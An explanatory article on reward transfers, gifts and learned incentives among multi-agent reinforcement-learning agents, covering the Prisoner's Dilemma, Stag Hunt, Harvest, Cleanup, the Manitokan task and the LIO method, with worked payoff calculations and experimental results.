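# Learned reward transfers and contracts between reinforcement-learning agents

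## What does it mean for one learning agent to pay another?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a reward transfer is any reward that one learning agent causes another to receive. Researchers study transfers mainly because self-interested agents that share an environment often earn less as a group than they could, and transfers are one possible remedy. An agent can give another a gift during play, learn a schedule of incentives, offer a contract before play starts, or hold a share in what another agent earns.

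*History Matters* (2026) contains a very small example. Two agents take turns choosing whether to help the other. After 5,000 episodes of training only on their own rewards, both had learned to refuse. In a second version, the agents could also transfer money to each other, and both helped at all ten of their turns in every episode. The explanation for this effect depends on how such agents learn.

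### Learning agents and Markov games

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode (one run of the game), usually with later rewards discounted. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the return that follows each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every reward.

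When several agents learn in the same world, the usual model is the Markov game. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set it out, a Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action (what all the agents do at that step), and a separate reward function for each agent. Agent *i* tries to maximise

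$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step *t*, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the joint action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The joint action inside the reward is what makes payment worth considering at all, since one agent's income can depend on what its neighbours do.

Most agents in this literature are independent learners. Each runs its own algorithm on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) links this instability to overly greedy behaviour, which often leads to mutual defection unless something modifies the rewards.

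### The Prisoner's Dilemma and two notions of equilibrium

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse when all act so. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game with one move and two actions, cooperate or defect. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, use these payoffs, with the row agent's reward first:

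| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting earns the row agent exactly 1 more in either case, so it is the dominant action, meaning the better one whatever the other agent does. The same is true for the column agent, so both defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated. Environmental welfare, the sum of all agents' rewards from the task excluding transfers, is −2 when both cooperate, −3 when one defects and −4 when both defect.

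An agent can have two motives to defect, which Du and colleagues call greed and fear. Greed means preferring to exploit a cooperator rather than cooperate with it (a payoff of 0 instead of −1), and fear means preferring mutual defection to being the lone cooperator (−2 instead of −3). Some social dilemmas involve only one of these motives, but the Prisoner's Dilemma involves both, and a payment can remove the greed without removing the fear.

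A set of policies, one per agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games that unfold over time, this definition is too weak, because it allows threats that no agent would carry out. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example with two agents beside a polluted river. One agent's policy is never to clean, whatever payment is offered, so the other offers nothing. Neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if a good offer did arrive, a self-interested agent would clean, because cleaning would bring it a higher return. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring that no agent could raise its expected return by changing its policy alone in any state of the game, including states that play never reaches.

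Both notions describe outcomes in which self-interested agents would have no reason to change their behavior. They don't guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach such an outcome, and much of the trouble with payments between agents arises because it may not.

### Harvest and Cleanup

In a game that lasts a thousand time steps, no single action counts as defecting, so *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) treats cooperation and defection as two sets of policies. A Markov game is then a sequential social dilemma if agents get more reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when they cooperate among defectors, and if greed or fear (or both) makes defection attractive to the individual. The definition in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025)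 is stronger because it requires the group's total reward to rise whenever any one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do.

Two grid worlds serve as the standard tests. In both, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Harvest, apples grow back faster the more uncollected apples there are nearby, and if agents strip a patch bare, nothing ever grows there again. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can, while the group does best if everyone holds back. This is a commons dilemma. Willis and colleagues show how much of the difficulty comes from company. They trained agents in a version called Commons Harvest while adding players one at a time. The total reward was highest with a single agent. With two to four players all five training runs still kept the orchard in good shape, and with five to seven it collapsed. The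 picker keeps the whole benefit of an apple, and the cost in lost regrowth falls on everyone, so each extra player lowers the price of greed. (Coordination also gets harder with more players, so the incentives need not explain all of the loss.)

In Cleanup, apples grow more slowly as waste fills a river or aquifer, and above a threshold they stop growing. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the waste starts just past that threshold, so there is nothing to eat until an agent cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, so an agent that stays in the orchard while others clean does better than the cleaners, but if every agent stays there, none of them eats. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give something up to provide something that everyone enjoys. One willing agent may not be enough, since Willis and colleagues note that under the default settings the river fills faster than a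 single agent can clean it.

Hughes and colleagues checked that Harvest and Cleanup are dilemmas by controlling which agents cooperated. In Harvest, they barred some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. This let them plot the average payoffs to a cooperator and to a defector against the number of cooperators, in what is known as a Schelling diagram.

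In Cleanup, the best outcome is a division of labour, and a payment would reward an agent for cleaning the river, a visible act that otherwise leaves it with few or no apples. In Harvest, a payment would have to reward restraint, which is harder to observe and to price. Published versions of both environments also differ in the number of agents and in whether an agent can fine its neighbours or temporarily remove them from play, so scores from separate papers are rarely comparable.

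*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current language models in two social dilemmas of this kind, one of them a five-agent descendant of Cleanup, and no model fully resolved either. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return and one of the most even distributions of reward. One agent wrote that it could rely on the others to clean while it focused on harvesting.

### What a payment changes

Work on reinforcement learning long assumed that rewards come from the environment alone. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption and let agents reward each other. With transfers, the number an agent receives at each step becomes

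**altered reward = environment reward + transfers received − transfers charged**

The environment reward is the reward an agent gets from the task. The agent that gives a transfer is the payer, and the agent that receives it is the recipient. The altered reward replaces the old one, and the rest of the learning process can stay the same.

Payment between learning agents involves less than payment between people. The recipient usually can't save what it receives or spend it on something else. The payment changes the signal that the recipient's algorithm is trying to increase, and the recipient's behaviour changes only as far as training on that signal changes its policy. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that a payment therefore affects the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, generally spread over several episodes,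 whereas standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with benefits in the same episode. A payer can therefore give up reward to make a useful payment and see no sign that it was useful.

In game theory, the reward is what the player wants, and a payment the player knows of in advance changes its best choice at once. A learning agent may fail to learn from an offer that would convince a rational player.

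The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the game-theoretic reading. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts from the game above with 1 added to every payoff, and lets each player commit, before play, to pay 1 unit if the other cooperates. In the payoffs used here, two cooperators pay each other 1 and stay at −1 each. A lone cooperator gets −3 + 1 = −2, and the defector gets 0 − 1 = −1. Defection used to yield 1 more than cooperation and now yields the same, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, though mutual defection remains one too. If both players promise any amount above 1, cooperation is dominant. When both cooperate, the payments cancel, leaving neither agent richer or poorer from the transfers.

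Hughes and colleagues made agents cooperate better by subtracting from an agent's reward when it earned more, or less, than the others. This penalty resembles a transfer but isn't one, because it is built into the agent's own reward and no other agent imposes it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) object in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt such a preference, and that the extra reward often has no explained origin. In a transfer, the extra reward comes from the agent that pays it.

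The idea is much older in economics. Guttman and Varian studied schemes in which people match one another's contributions to a public good, and economists who study principals and agents ask how an employer should tie pay to work. Jackson and Wilkie let the players of any game commit to side payments before they act and found, as Geffner and colleagues recount, that such payments can also make the group worse off.

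### Four ways in which payments differ

Gifts, learned incentives, contracts and reward shares all fit the formula for the altered reward, but they are quite different bargains.

| | Does the payer bear the full cost? | Does a promise come before play? | Can the recipient refuse? | What sets the amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Depends on the version | No | No | A single action of the payer |
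| Learned incentive | Not in the reward its policy learns from | No | No | The recipient's actions, as the payer observes them |
| Contract | Yes | Yes | Yes, before play | States and joint actions |
| Reward share | Yes | Yes | Yes in principle | The total return |

Lupu and Precup tested gifts that reduce the giver's reward and gifts that don't. In their zero-sum version, an agent that sends a gift loses the same amount itself, so the payment is funded and the sum of rewards is unchanged. In their budgeted versions, the agent gives from a stock it could not have kept, so it loses nothing. These gifts are unfunded and add new reward to the system, which anyone who measures welfare by summing the altered rewards will count as a gain. Learned incentives are harder to classify. In the method of Yang and colleagues, the payer has a separate incentive function that decides the payments, and the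 cost of giving enters only the training of that function. They leave this cost out of the reward from which the payer's ordinary policy learns because that policy doesn't choose the payments and so shouldn't be penalized for them. This is sensible for training, but it means that a payment is added to the recipient's reward without being subtracted from the reward that trains the payer's policy.

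**Promise.** A gift comes without prior commitment, so the recipient can only guess from experience whether helping will earn another. The recipient of a learned incentive must also guess, because it knows the other agent's incentive function only through the rewards it receives. That function stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes. With a contract, the agents know the terms before they act. In the model of Christoffersen and colleagues, agents can't break an accepted contract, because it only changes the reward for each action and leaves them free to take any of them.

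Gifts and incentives do not need the recipient's consent. In Lupu and Precup's Harvest, a gift goes to whichever agents are within range of the giver. An incentive is added directly to the recipient's reward. A contract, however, takes effect only if every agent agrees. One agent proposes it, and if any other refuses, they all play the original game. An agent that can foresee both outcomes will therefore not accept a contract that leaves it worse off than no contract, whereas the recipient of a gift or an incentive lacks this protection. Willis and colleagues also present reward shares as a voluntary agreement, but in their experiments the researchers fixed the shares without the agents' agreement.

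**Amount.** A fully detailed contract has to name a transfer for every joint action in every state, which becomes impractical in larger games. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one state and four joint actions, but five agents with eight actions each, about the size of Cleanup in the work of Hughes and colleagues, have 32,768 joint actions in every state. Practical contracts use a simple rule instead, such as a fixed sum for each polluted square that an agent cleans.

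A reward share needs only one number. If each of *n* agents keeps a fraction *s* of its return $R_i$ and divides the rest equally among the others, its altered return is

$$R_i' = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Nobody has to list the actions that deserve payment, because anything that raises a neighbour's return now gives the agent a small reward. The agent also shares the neighbour's losses and the effects of luck. It still has to learn which of its own actions raised the neighbour's return. In Cleanup, that means connecting time spent cleaning the river with apples that another agent eats later.

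## Do agents cooperate once they can give reward away?

Gifts are the easiest of these payments to implement. The designer adds an action that sends reward to other agents, and the agents must learn whether it is useful. Lupu and Precup ran the first study of this kind with deep reinforcement learning, and they left the agents to learn entirely for themselves when to give.

### Ten agents in an orchard

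Ten agents played Harvest in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, whose input was only the squares in front of the agent. Besides moving and picking apples, an agent could fire a tagging beam, which put another agent out of play for 25 steps and gave the shooter no reward. It could also fire a gifting beam with the same range, which split a gift of 1, the value of one apple, equally among all the other agents it reached. Agents could not tell one another apart or see who had given what.

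Lupu and Precup compared one funded rule, zero-sum gifting, with two unfunded ones:

- Under the zero-sum rule, an agent may give as often as it likes and loses 1 each time.
- Under the fixed budget, each agent starts the episode with 40 units to give away and can't give once they are gone.
- Under the replenishable budget, an agent starts with nothing to give and gains 1 unit for every 2 apples it picks. Gifts from others don't add to the budget.

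A fourth group of agents had no gifting beam.

In this environment, agents without gifts strip the orchard as they get better at picking apples, and everyone's return collapses. They later recover by tagging each other so often that the number of active pickers falls to what the orchard can support. In Lupu and Precup's runs, the collapse lasted from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500. It was just as bad for agents with either kind of budget, even though the study counts gifts as part of the return, which can only raise those agents' scores. Agents with zero-sum gifts had a small dip and settled at their best performance near episode 2,500, almost 2,000 episodes before the others.

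That is a large difference, although the curves average only four settings of the learning parameters. Zero-sum gifting prevented a collapse, but the other groups eventually recovered on their own, and all four groups ended up with the same average number of agents in play and about the same equality of returns.

### Payment or a side effect of exploration?

Agents paying each other to leave apples on the trees is unlikely to explain why the orchard survived at the end of training, because gifting rates fell towards zero under all three rules. Agents with budgets still chose the gifting action now and then, but only as a way of standing still once they had nothing left to give.

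Lupu and Precup's main explanation is exploration. A deep Q-network learns what its actions do by trying some of them at random. In this study, agents acted entirely at random at first and less so as training went on, and some of their random actions were gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, a random gift reduced the agent's reward by 1 whenever another agent stood in range, and the agent could avoid the loss by tagging whoever was in front of it. Zero-sum agents therefore had a reason to master the tagging beam well before apples ran short, and only had to use it more when returns began to drop.

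The firing data support this. For most of the collapse period, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts and less than half as often as agents with budgets. Yet they kept more of their neighbours out of play, so they must have been aiming better.

If this is right, giving helped because the giver lost reward, and the agents would have learned the same lesson if the unit had vanished. A beam that takes reward from its user whenever another agent is in range, and gives it to no one, would test this, but the study has no such condition.

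Some evidence suggests that the gifts did more than this. Lupu and Precup saved the networks at intervals during training and tested them without retraining. They disabled both beams, so each agent took its best remaining action. All four groups eventually became greedy and ruined the orchard, so none had learned lasting restraint. But between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, zero-sum agents made the apples last longer than the others did, and sometimes left an isolated apple alone. Lupu and Precup believe that agents had been using gifts to encourage restraint.

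This is the study's best evidence for an effect of the gifts themselves, but it is indirect. Each gift went to every agent in the beam, careful or greedy, and the recipients couldn't identify the giver. Lupu and Precup do not report whether agents gave more to neighbours who held back. Early tagging could produce the same pattern. An agent that trains with fewer active rivals is more likely to find an apple still there when it comes back, and may learn some patience that lasts for a while after the beams are gone.

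Agents under the budgeted rules also received gifts, so if receiving gifts taught restraint, one would expect these agents to show at least a little of the benefit. Lupu and Precup argue that a budgeted giver loses no reward immediately when its gift reaches another agent, so it has trouble learning the range of the beam. That may well be true, but in this explanation too, the advantage comes from what the giver learns by losing reward.

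Most of the result, then, looks like a side effect of exploring with an action that lowers the agent's own reward. Lupu and Precup largely acknowledge this. They suggest that lasting generosity would require a way to identify agents that take gifts and give nothing back, which their Harvest agents lacked.

### Why gifts leave the equilibria alone

Game theory gives a simple reason for the gifts to die out. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, add zero-sum gifts to an arbitrary game with one move. Each of *N* players chooses an ordinary action $s_i$ and, at the same moment, a gift $g_i \geq 0$ that the other players share equally. If $\mu_i(\mathbf{s})$ is player *i*'s payoff in the original game, its payoff with gifts is

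$$\bar{\mu}_i = \mu_i(\mathbf{s}) - g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

Player *i*'s gift appears only in the middle term, so for any fixed choices by the other players, cutting the gift to zero raises player *i*'s payoff by exactly $g_i$. Giving nothing therefore strictly dominates giving something, and no player gives anything in a Nash equilibrium. When all gifts are zero, the payoffs are those of the original game, so the equilibria are the original ones with "give nothing" added to each player's strategy.

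Wang and colleagues prove this for pure strategies, in which each player picks one action with certainty. The same argument applies to equilibria in which players randomise, because no player in equilibrium plays a strictly dominated action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium when players can give gifts. If the payer chooses the gift at the same moment as the recipient chooses its action, the gift adds the same amount to the recipient's payoff whether it cooperates or defects, so it doesn't change which action is better. A promise to pay the other player only if it cooperates can change the game, because it raises the payoff for cooperating but not for defecting.

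The result has limits. In a repeated game, a player can respond to a gift in the next round, and Wang and colleagues note that new equilibria may then appear in which an agent's behaviour depends on having received a gift. The result also does not show which equilibrium learning agents will reach when a game has more than one.

### Choosing the better equilibrium in a Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt is the standard example of a game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. Two players each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or to forage for mushrooms, which either can do alone. Wang and colleagues use these payoffs:

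| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | *r*, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, *r* | 1, 1 |

The payoff for hunting alone, *r*, is −2, −6 or −10 in the low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk versions. Hunting together and foraging together are both Nash equilibria. A player whose partner hunts does best by hunting too, so players have no incentive to forage out of greed. They do have a strong incentive to forage out of fear, because a player whose partner forages would receive *r* for hunting.

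Suppose a player thinks its partner will hunt with probability *p*. Hunting gives it $2p + r(1-p)$ on average and foraging gives it 1, so hunting is better only if

$$p > \frac{1-r}{2-r}$$

Hunting earns more than foraging only if the partner hunts more than three times in four at low risk, seven in eight at medium risk, and eleven in twelve at high risk. Untrained agents choose roughly at random, so they hunt far less often than that. At medium risk, hunting with a partner who flips a coin earns −2 on average, against 1 for foraging, so both agents learn to forage, and then neither gains by switching to hunting alone.

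Whether a pair learns to hunt depends on where it starts. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that equilibrium. Wang and colleagues computed the basins for agents that follow the exact gradient of their expected payoff, and found that zero-sum gifts enlarge the basin of the hunting equilibrium. Larger gifts enlarged it more.

They then trained deep Q-networks, which must learn the payoffs by playing. In most of these experiments a gift was worth 10, several times the payoff of a successful hunt. Each figure in the table is the share of 1,024 runs that reached the best equilibrium.

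| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Three players, medium risk | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, medium risk | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, medium risk | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Assurance (hunting alone pays 0, foraging alone pays 0) | 56.8% | 63.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that gifts help when coordination is risky. Their results support this, though roughly four in five pairs still ended up foraging in the two-player games, and the benefit shrank as the number of players grew. When the risk was low, gifts did slight harm. They suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, which outweighs the benefit of gifts when there is little risk.

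### How can an action that everyone abandons help?

Wang and colleagues argue that gifts reduce the recipient's risk by offsetting some of the loss from hunting alone. The payoffs don't fit this explanation very well.

 

If the partner forages and gives 10, then at medium risk hunting alone yields −6 + 10 = 4 and foraging yields 1 + 10 = 11. Foraging is still better by 7, as it was without the gift.

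Gifts change how the giver learns. In the exact-gradient model, an agent keeps a score for each of four actions (hunt or forage, with or without a gift) and takes higher-scoring actions more often. Each score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times the difference between its payoff and the agent's average payoff. Receiving a gift raises every action's payoff and the average by the same amount, so it has no effect on these differences. Giving one lowers the giver's average payoff, which makes both actions without a gift look better by comparison.

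Suppose two agents at medium risk each hunt 80% of the time. Without gifts, hunting earns 0.4 on average and foraging earns 1, so the agents hunt less and less and end up foraging. Now suppose each agent also gives away 10 half of the time, whichever action it takes. Giving reduces an agent's reward so much that the scores for hunting without a gift and foraging without a gift both rise. But hunting starts out four times as common, so its no-gift score rises about three and a half times as fast (1.95 against 0.55). By the time the agents have nearly stopped giving, they hunt more than seven times in eight, and at that rate hunting earns more than foraging even without gifts.

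In this model, gifts help because agents learn to stop giving them, not because the recipient gains. Something similar seems to have happened with forced gifts in Harvest. The arithmetic doesn't establish what happened in the runs with deep Q-networks, which learn by a different update. With gifts, the two-player success rate in those runs was about 20% at every level of risk, while without them it ranged from 0% to 25%. This suggests that random gains and losses of 10 may have obscured the payoffs that otherwise drive agents away from hunting.

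### Gifting in small repeated games

Gifting is now mainly a baseline for other methods, including learned incentives and contracts. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested it in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken. (In Chicken, each player does best by daring while the other backs down, and both do worst if both dare.) The agents were Q-learners that used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. Each setting had 15 runs of 2,000 episodes, with 50 rounds per episode. A gift was worth 1, and agents with a budget could give away 10 units per episode.

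The ranking of the rules was the reverse of that in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving and settled into mutual defection, as did agents without gifts. Agents with a budget had short spells of cooperation but did poorly overall. In the Stag Hunt, zero-sum agents did not learn to hunt with a partner that had just cooperated, while budget agents partly succeeded. In Chicken, one zero-sum agent ended up exploiting the other almost completely.

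This is what one would expect if zero-sum gifts helped in Harvest by teaching agents to tag. A matrix game has no tagging beam, so losing reward by giving teaches an agent only to stop giving. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Kölle and colleagues let agents see each other's previous moves but not each other's gifts, which removes the most natural way for agents to reciprocate gifts. Their quantum circuits also did worse than an ordinary neural network in a separate Harvest test, so they may be weak learners.

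The same experiments included MATE, a fixed protocol for exchanging reward tokens. An agent whose prospects aren't getting worse sends its partner a token worth 1. The partner replies with another 1 if the token leaves it no worse off than it expected to be, and with −1 otherwise. The best version of MATE reached mutual cooperation in over 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents can't choose whether to send tokens, and sending them doesn't reduce their own reward, so they can't learn to stop the exchange. The designers built in the reciprocity that gifting was supposed to let agents discover.

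Cooperation also depends on the size of the gift. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* points out that studies of gifting and similar methods tend to use a value of 1 without testing whether it suits the game. For MATE in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, a token of 1 is just large enough to sustain cooperation. If every payoff is multiplied by ten, the token has to be 10, although the dilemma is the same. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a riskier Stag Hunt needs a larger gift. In Harvest, a gift of 1 split among four neighbours is worth a quarter of an apple to each. Some failures of gifting may therefore be due to the gift size chosen rather than to gifting itself.

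### When giving is free but nobody sees it

Besides the loss to the giver, another obstacle is that the giver has to connect its gift with a benefit that arrives later, through another agent's behaviour. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards isolate this difficulty in the Manitokan task, named after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find.

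Two agents share a small grid with one key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent gets a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent gets a further 1 if both doors are open. The first agent to find the key should therefore open its door and then drop the key for the other. Dropping the key is not a transfer in the sense used so far, because the key is a useful object and not a reward. Keeping the key after opening the door brings no advantage, so there is no social dilemma, only the problem of learning which action led to the reward.

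Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents on the task with nine learning methods, several of them designed for cooperation between agents. With every method, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Under some methods, agents still learned to open one door, so they were able to learn to carry a key to a door. But the agents stopped dropping the key. Telling them whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help.

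When Malenfant and Richards also showed each agent its own previous action, plain policy-gradient agents (which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly) began to collect the shared reward far more often than chance. The networks had a memory, so an agent could now connect the reward with having dropped the key earlier. The more elaborate methods tested with the same information still failed, and Malenfant and Richards don't fully know why.

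Even the successful agents were erratic from run to run. The value of dropping the key depends on whether the partner has learned to use it, and the partner is still learning. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the learning rule that accounts for this. A version that uses only the agent's own policy gave the steadiest results, but the designer must separate the shared reward from the individual one in advance.

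Giving away reward poses the same problem, and the giver also loses reward. If agents can't reliably learn to give away a key they no longer need, it is not surprising that they stop giving away apples.

### A payment that buys the action

In the money experiment in *History Matters*, two agents went from never helping to always helping, which looks like a counterexample. Helping lowered the helper's reward by 1 and raised the other agent's by 100. With ten turns each, full cooperation gave each agent a return of 10 × 100 − 10 × 1 = 990, while without money both got 0.

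Each agent started with one unit of money. Before an agent took its turn, the other agent decided whether to offer it one unit for help. If the offering agent paid, the rules required the recipient to help, so the payment was not a gift.

This makes the learning problem much easier than in Harvest or the Manitokan task. The payer hands over a unit of money and receives a reward of 100 in the same step, so even a simple Q-learner can learn that paying is worthwhile. The recipient doesn't have to work out what the payment was for. The payer also loses no reward by paying, because money in this experiment is a separate balance, which each agent can observe and can use only to buy help later. Since the agents take turns, the unit that one spends comes back when the other needs help, and neither runs out.

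The experiment compares this arrangement only with having no money at all. It has no condition in which the recipient could take the unit and still refuse, so the cooperation may come entirely from the binding sale rather than from the money as an incentive.

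## How can an agent learn which payments change another agent's behaviour?

When a payment doesn't buy an action outright, the payer has to wait for the recipient to learn from it. Yang and colleagues illustrate this problem with a small game called the Escape Room. Two agents can each move to a lever or to a door, and an agent can leave through the door only if the other pulls the lever. The agent that leaves gets 10 and ends the episode, and the agent at the lever loses 1. If neither goes to the lever, an agent loses 1 for each move. The best joint return is 10 − 1 = 9, which requires one agent to take the loss.

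Suppose the first agent can send the second 2 units after seeing what the second has done. If the second agent has just gone to the lever, the first can walk out with 10 whether or not it pays, so paying only loses it 2 units in that episode. Paying does make the second agent slightly more likely to pull the lever in later episodes. But ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't credit the payment with a benefit that comes so late, so the first agent learns not to pay.

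Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), calculates how a payment changes the recipient's learning, so the payer doesn't have to wait for the effect to appear in its own rewards.

### Learning through the recipient's update

A LIO agent has a policy and an incentive function, which train separately. The policy chooses the agent's actions and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from both environment reward and the incentives the agent receives. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a payment for each of them. Payments range from zero to a fixed maximum (3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games), so a LIO agent can reward other agents but can't fine them. Yang and colleagues chose maximums large enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating.

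Payer *i*'s incentive function has adjustable parameters $\eta_i$, and recipient *j*'s policy has adjustable parameters $\theta_j$. One round of training has four steps.

1. All agents play an episode. At every step, recipient *j* gets its environment reward plus the incentives that the other agents give it.

2. Each recipient updates its policy on this total:

$$\hat\theta_j = \theta_j + \beta \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_j} \log \pi_j(a_t^j \mid o_t^j)\; G_t^j$$

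Here $\beta$ is the learning rate, $a_t^j$ and $o_t^j$ are the recipient's action and observation, and $G_t^j$ is the discounted sum of its rewards, including incentives, from step *t* onwards. The update makes actions followed by high returns more likely.

3. The agents play a fresh episode with their new policies.

4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase

$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat r_t^{\,i,\text{env}}\right] - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{j \neq i} r^j_{\eta_i,t}$$

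The first term is the payer's environment return in the fresh episode. The second is the total it gave away in the first episode, multiplied by a cost weight $\alpha$. Incentives that the payer receives don't appear, because its policy already learns from them.

The method works because $G_t^j$ depends on $\eta_i$. If the payer had given slightly more for an action, the recipient's update would have raised the probability of that action slightly more, and the formula in step 2 gives the exact amount. By the chain rule, the gradient of the first term is

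$$\sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat\theta_j\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i$$

The first factor is the payment's effect on the recipient's new policy. The second is that policy's effect on the payer's environment return, which the payer estimates from the fresh episode. If either is zero, the payment is useless and the gradient does not increase it. The payer also learns nothing about paying for an action the recipient never tries, so Yang and colleagues make all agents keep a minimum rate of random exploration.

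This gives the payer a signal after a single update by the recipient, but in the basic version the payer must know the recipient's policy parameters and learning rule. A decentralised version fits a model of the recipient's policy to the actions it has taken, then works out how that model would change if it learned from the payments. The payer no longer needs the parameters, but it still has to know what the recipient observes and earns, and that the recipient learns by policy gradients.

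An earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), also takes a gradient through another agent's learning. A LOLA agent influences the other agent only through its own moves in the game, and it anticipates the other's next update. A LIO agent can influence the other by giving it rewards, so it doesn't have to distort its own play, and it measures the result after the recipient has learned.

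### The Prisoner's Dilemma worked through

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let $\theta$ be the recipient's probability of cooperating. The payer gives $\eta_C$ when the recipient cooperates and $\eta_D$ when it defects. Cooperating costs the recipient exactly 1 whatever the payer does, so one step along the exact gradient gives

$$\hat\theta = \theta + k\,(\eta_C - \eta_D - 1)$$

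where *k* is a positive constant. The recipient cooperates more after the update only if the incentive for cooperating exceeds the incentive for defecting by more than 1.

The payer gains 2 when its partner switches from defecting to cooperating, whether the payer itself cooperates (−3 to −1) or defects (−2 to 0). Each update of the incentive function therefore raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$ by the same fixed amount. The gap between them may start below 1, in which case the recipient cooperates less and less until the growing gap passes 1, and then cooperation rises. When both agents use LIO, each influences the other in this way, and Yang and colleagues prove that they converge to mutual cooperation.

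The proof omits the cost term, so the payer loses nothing by paying, and a payment just above 1 has no advantage over a much larger one. With these payoffs, an agent that bore the full cost could still gain, since a payment of a little over 1 brings a benefit of 2, but the proof doesn't show that such an agent would learn to pay.

In 20 runs that used sampled episodes instead of exact gradients, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2 per round. The cost weight was zero in these runs too.

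Yang and colleagues also paired one LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner that couldn't pay. The ordinary learner ended up cooperating while the LIO agent defected, for a joint reward near −3. The algebra predicts this outcome. The LIO agent raises its incentive until its partner cooperates, but defecting remains the LIO agent's dominant action because nobody pays it. Two LIO agents cooperate only because each pays the other.

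### Levers, doors and a dirty river

The Escape Room experiments used 20 runs per method, with two players and with three. In the three-player game, two agents have to pull the lever, so the best joint return is 10 − 2 = 8. LIO agents came close to this and to the two-player optimum of 9. They also reached the optimum in a five-player game with three agents at the lever. The decentralised version of LIO solved the two- and three-player games but learned more slowly.

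Ordinary policy-gradient agents stayed where they were or headed for the door, and their joint return was negative. Yang and colleagues then gave such agents an ordinary action for sending reward, which deducted the same amount from the sender's own reward. Some agents could send only a fixed amount (2, 1.5 or 1.1), and others could choose the amount. These agents sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run. Results also varied widely for LOLA agents with the same extra actions.

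LIO agents learned to pay selectively. An agent that ended up at the lever had received incentives for pulling it and almost nothing for other actions. The agent that left through the door received almost nothing, because paying it didn't benefit the others and the cost term discouraged payments.

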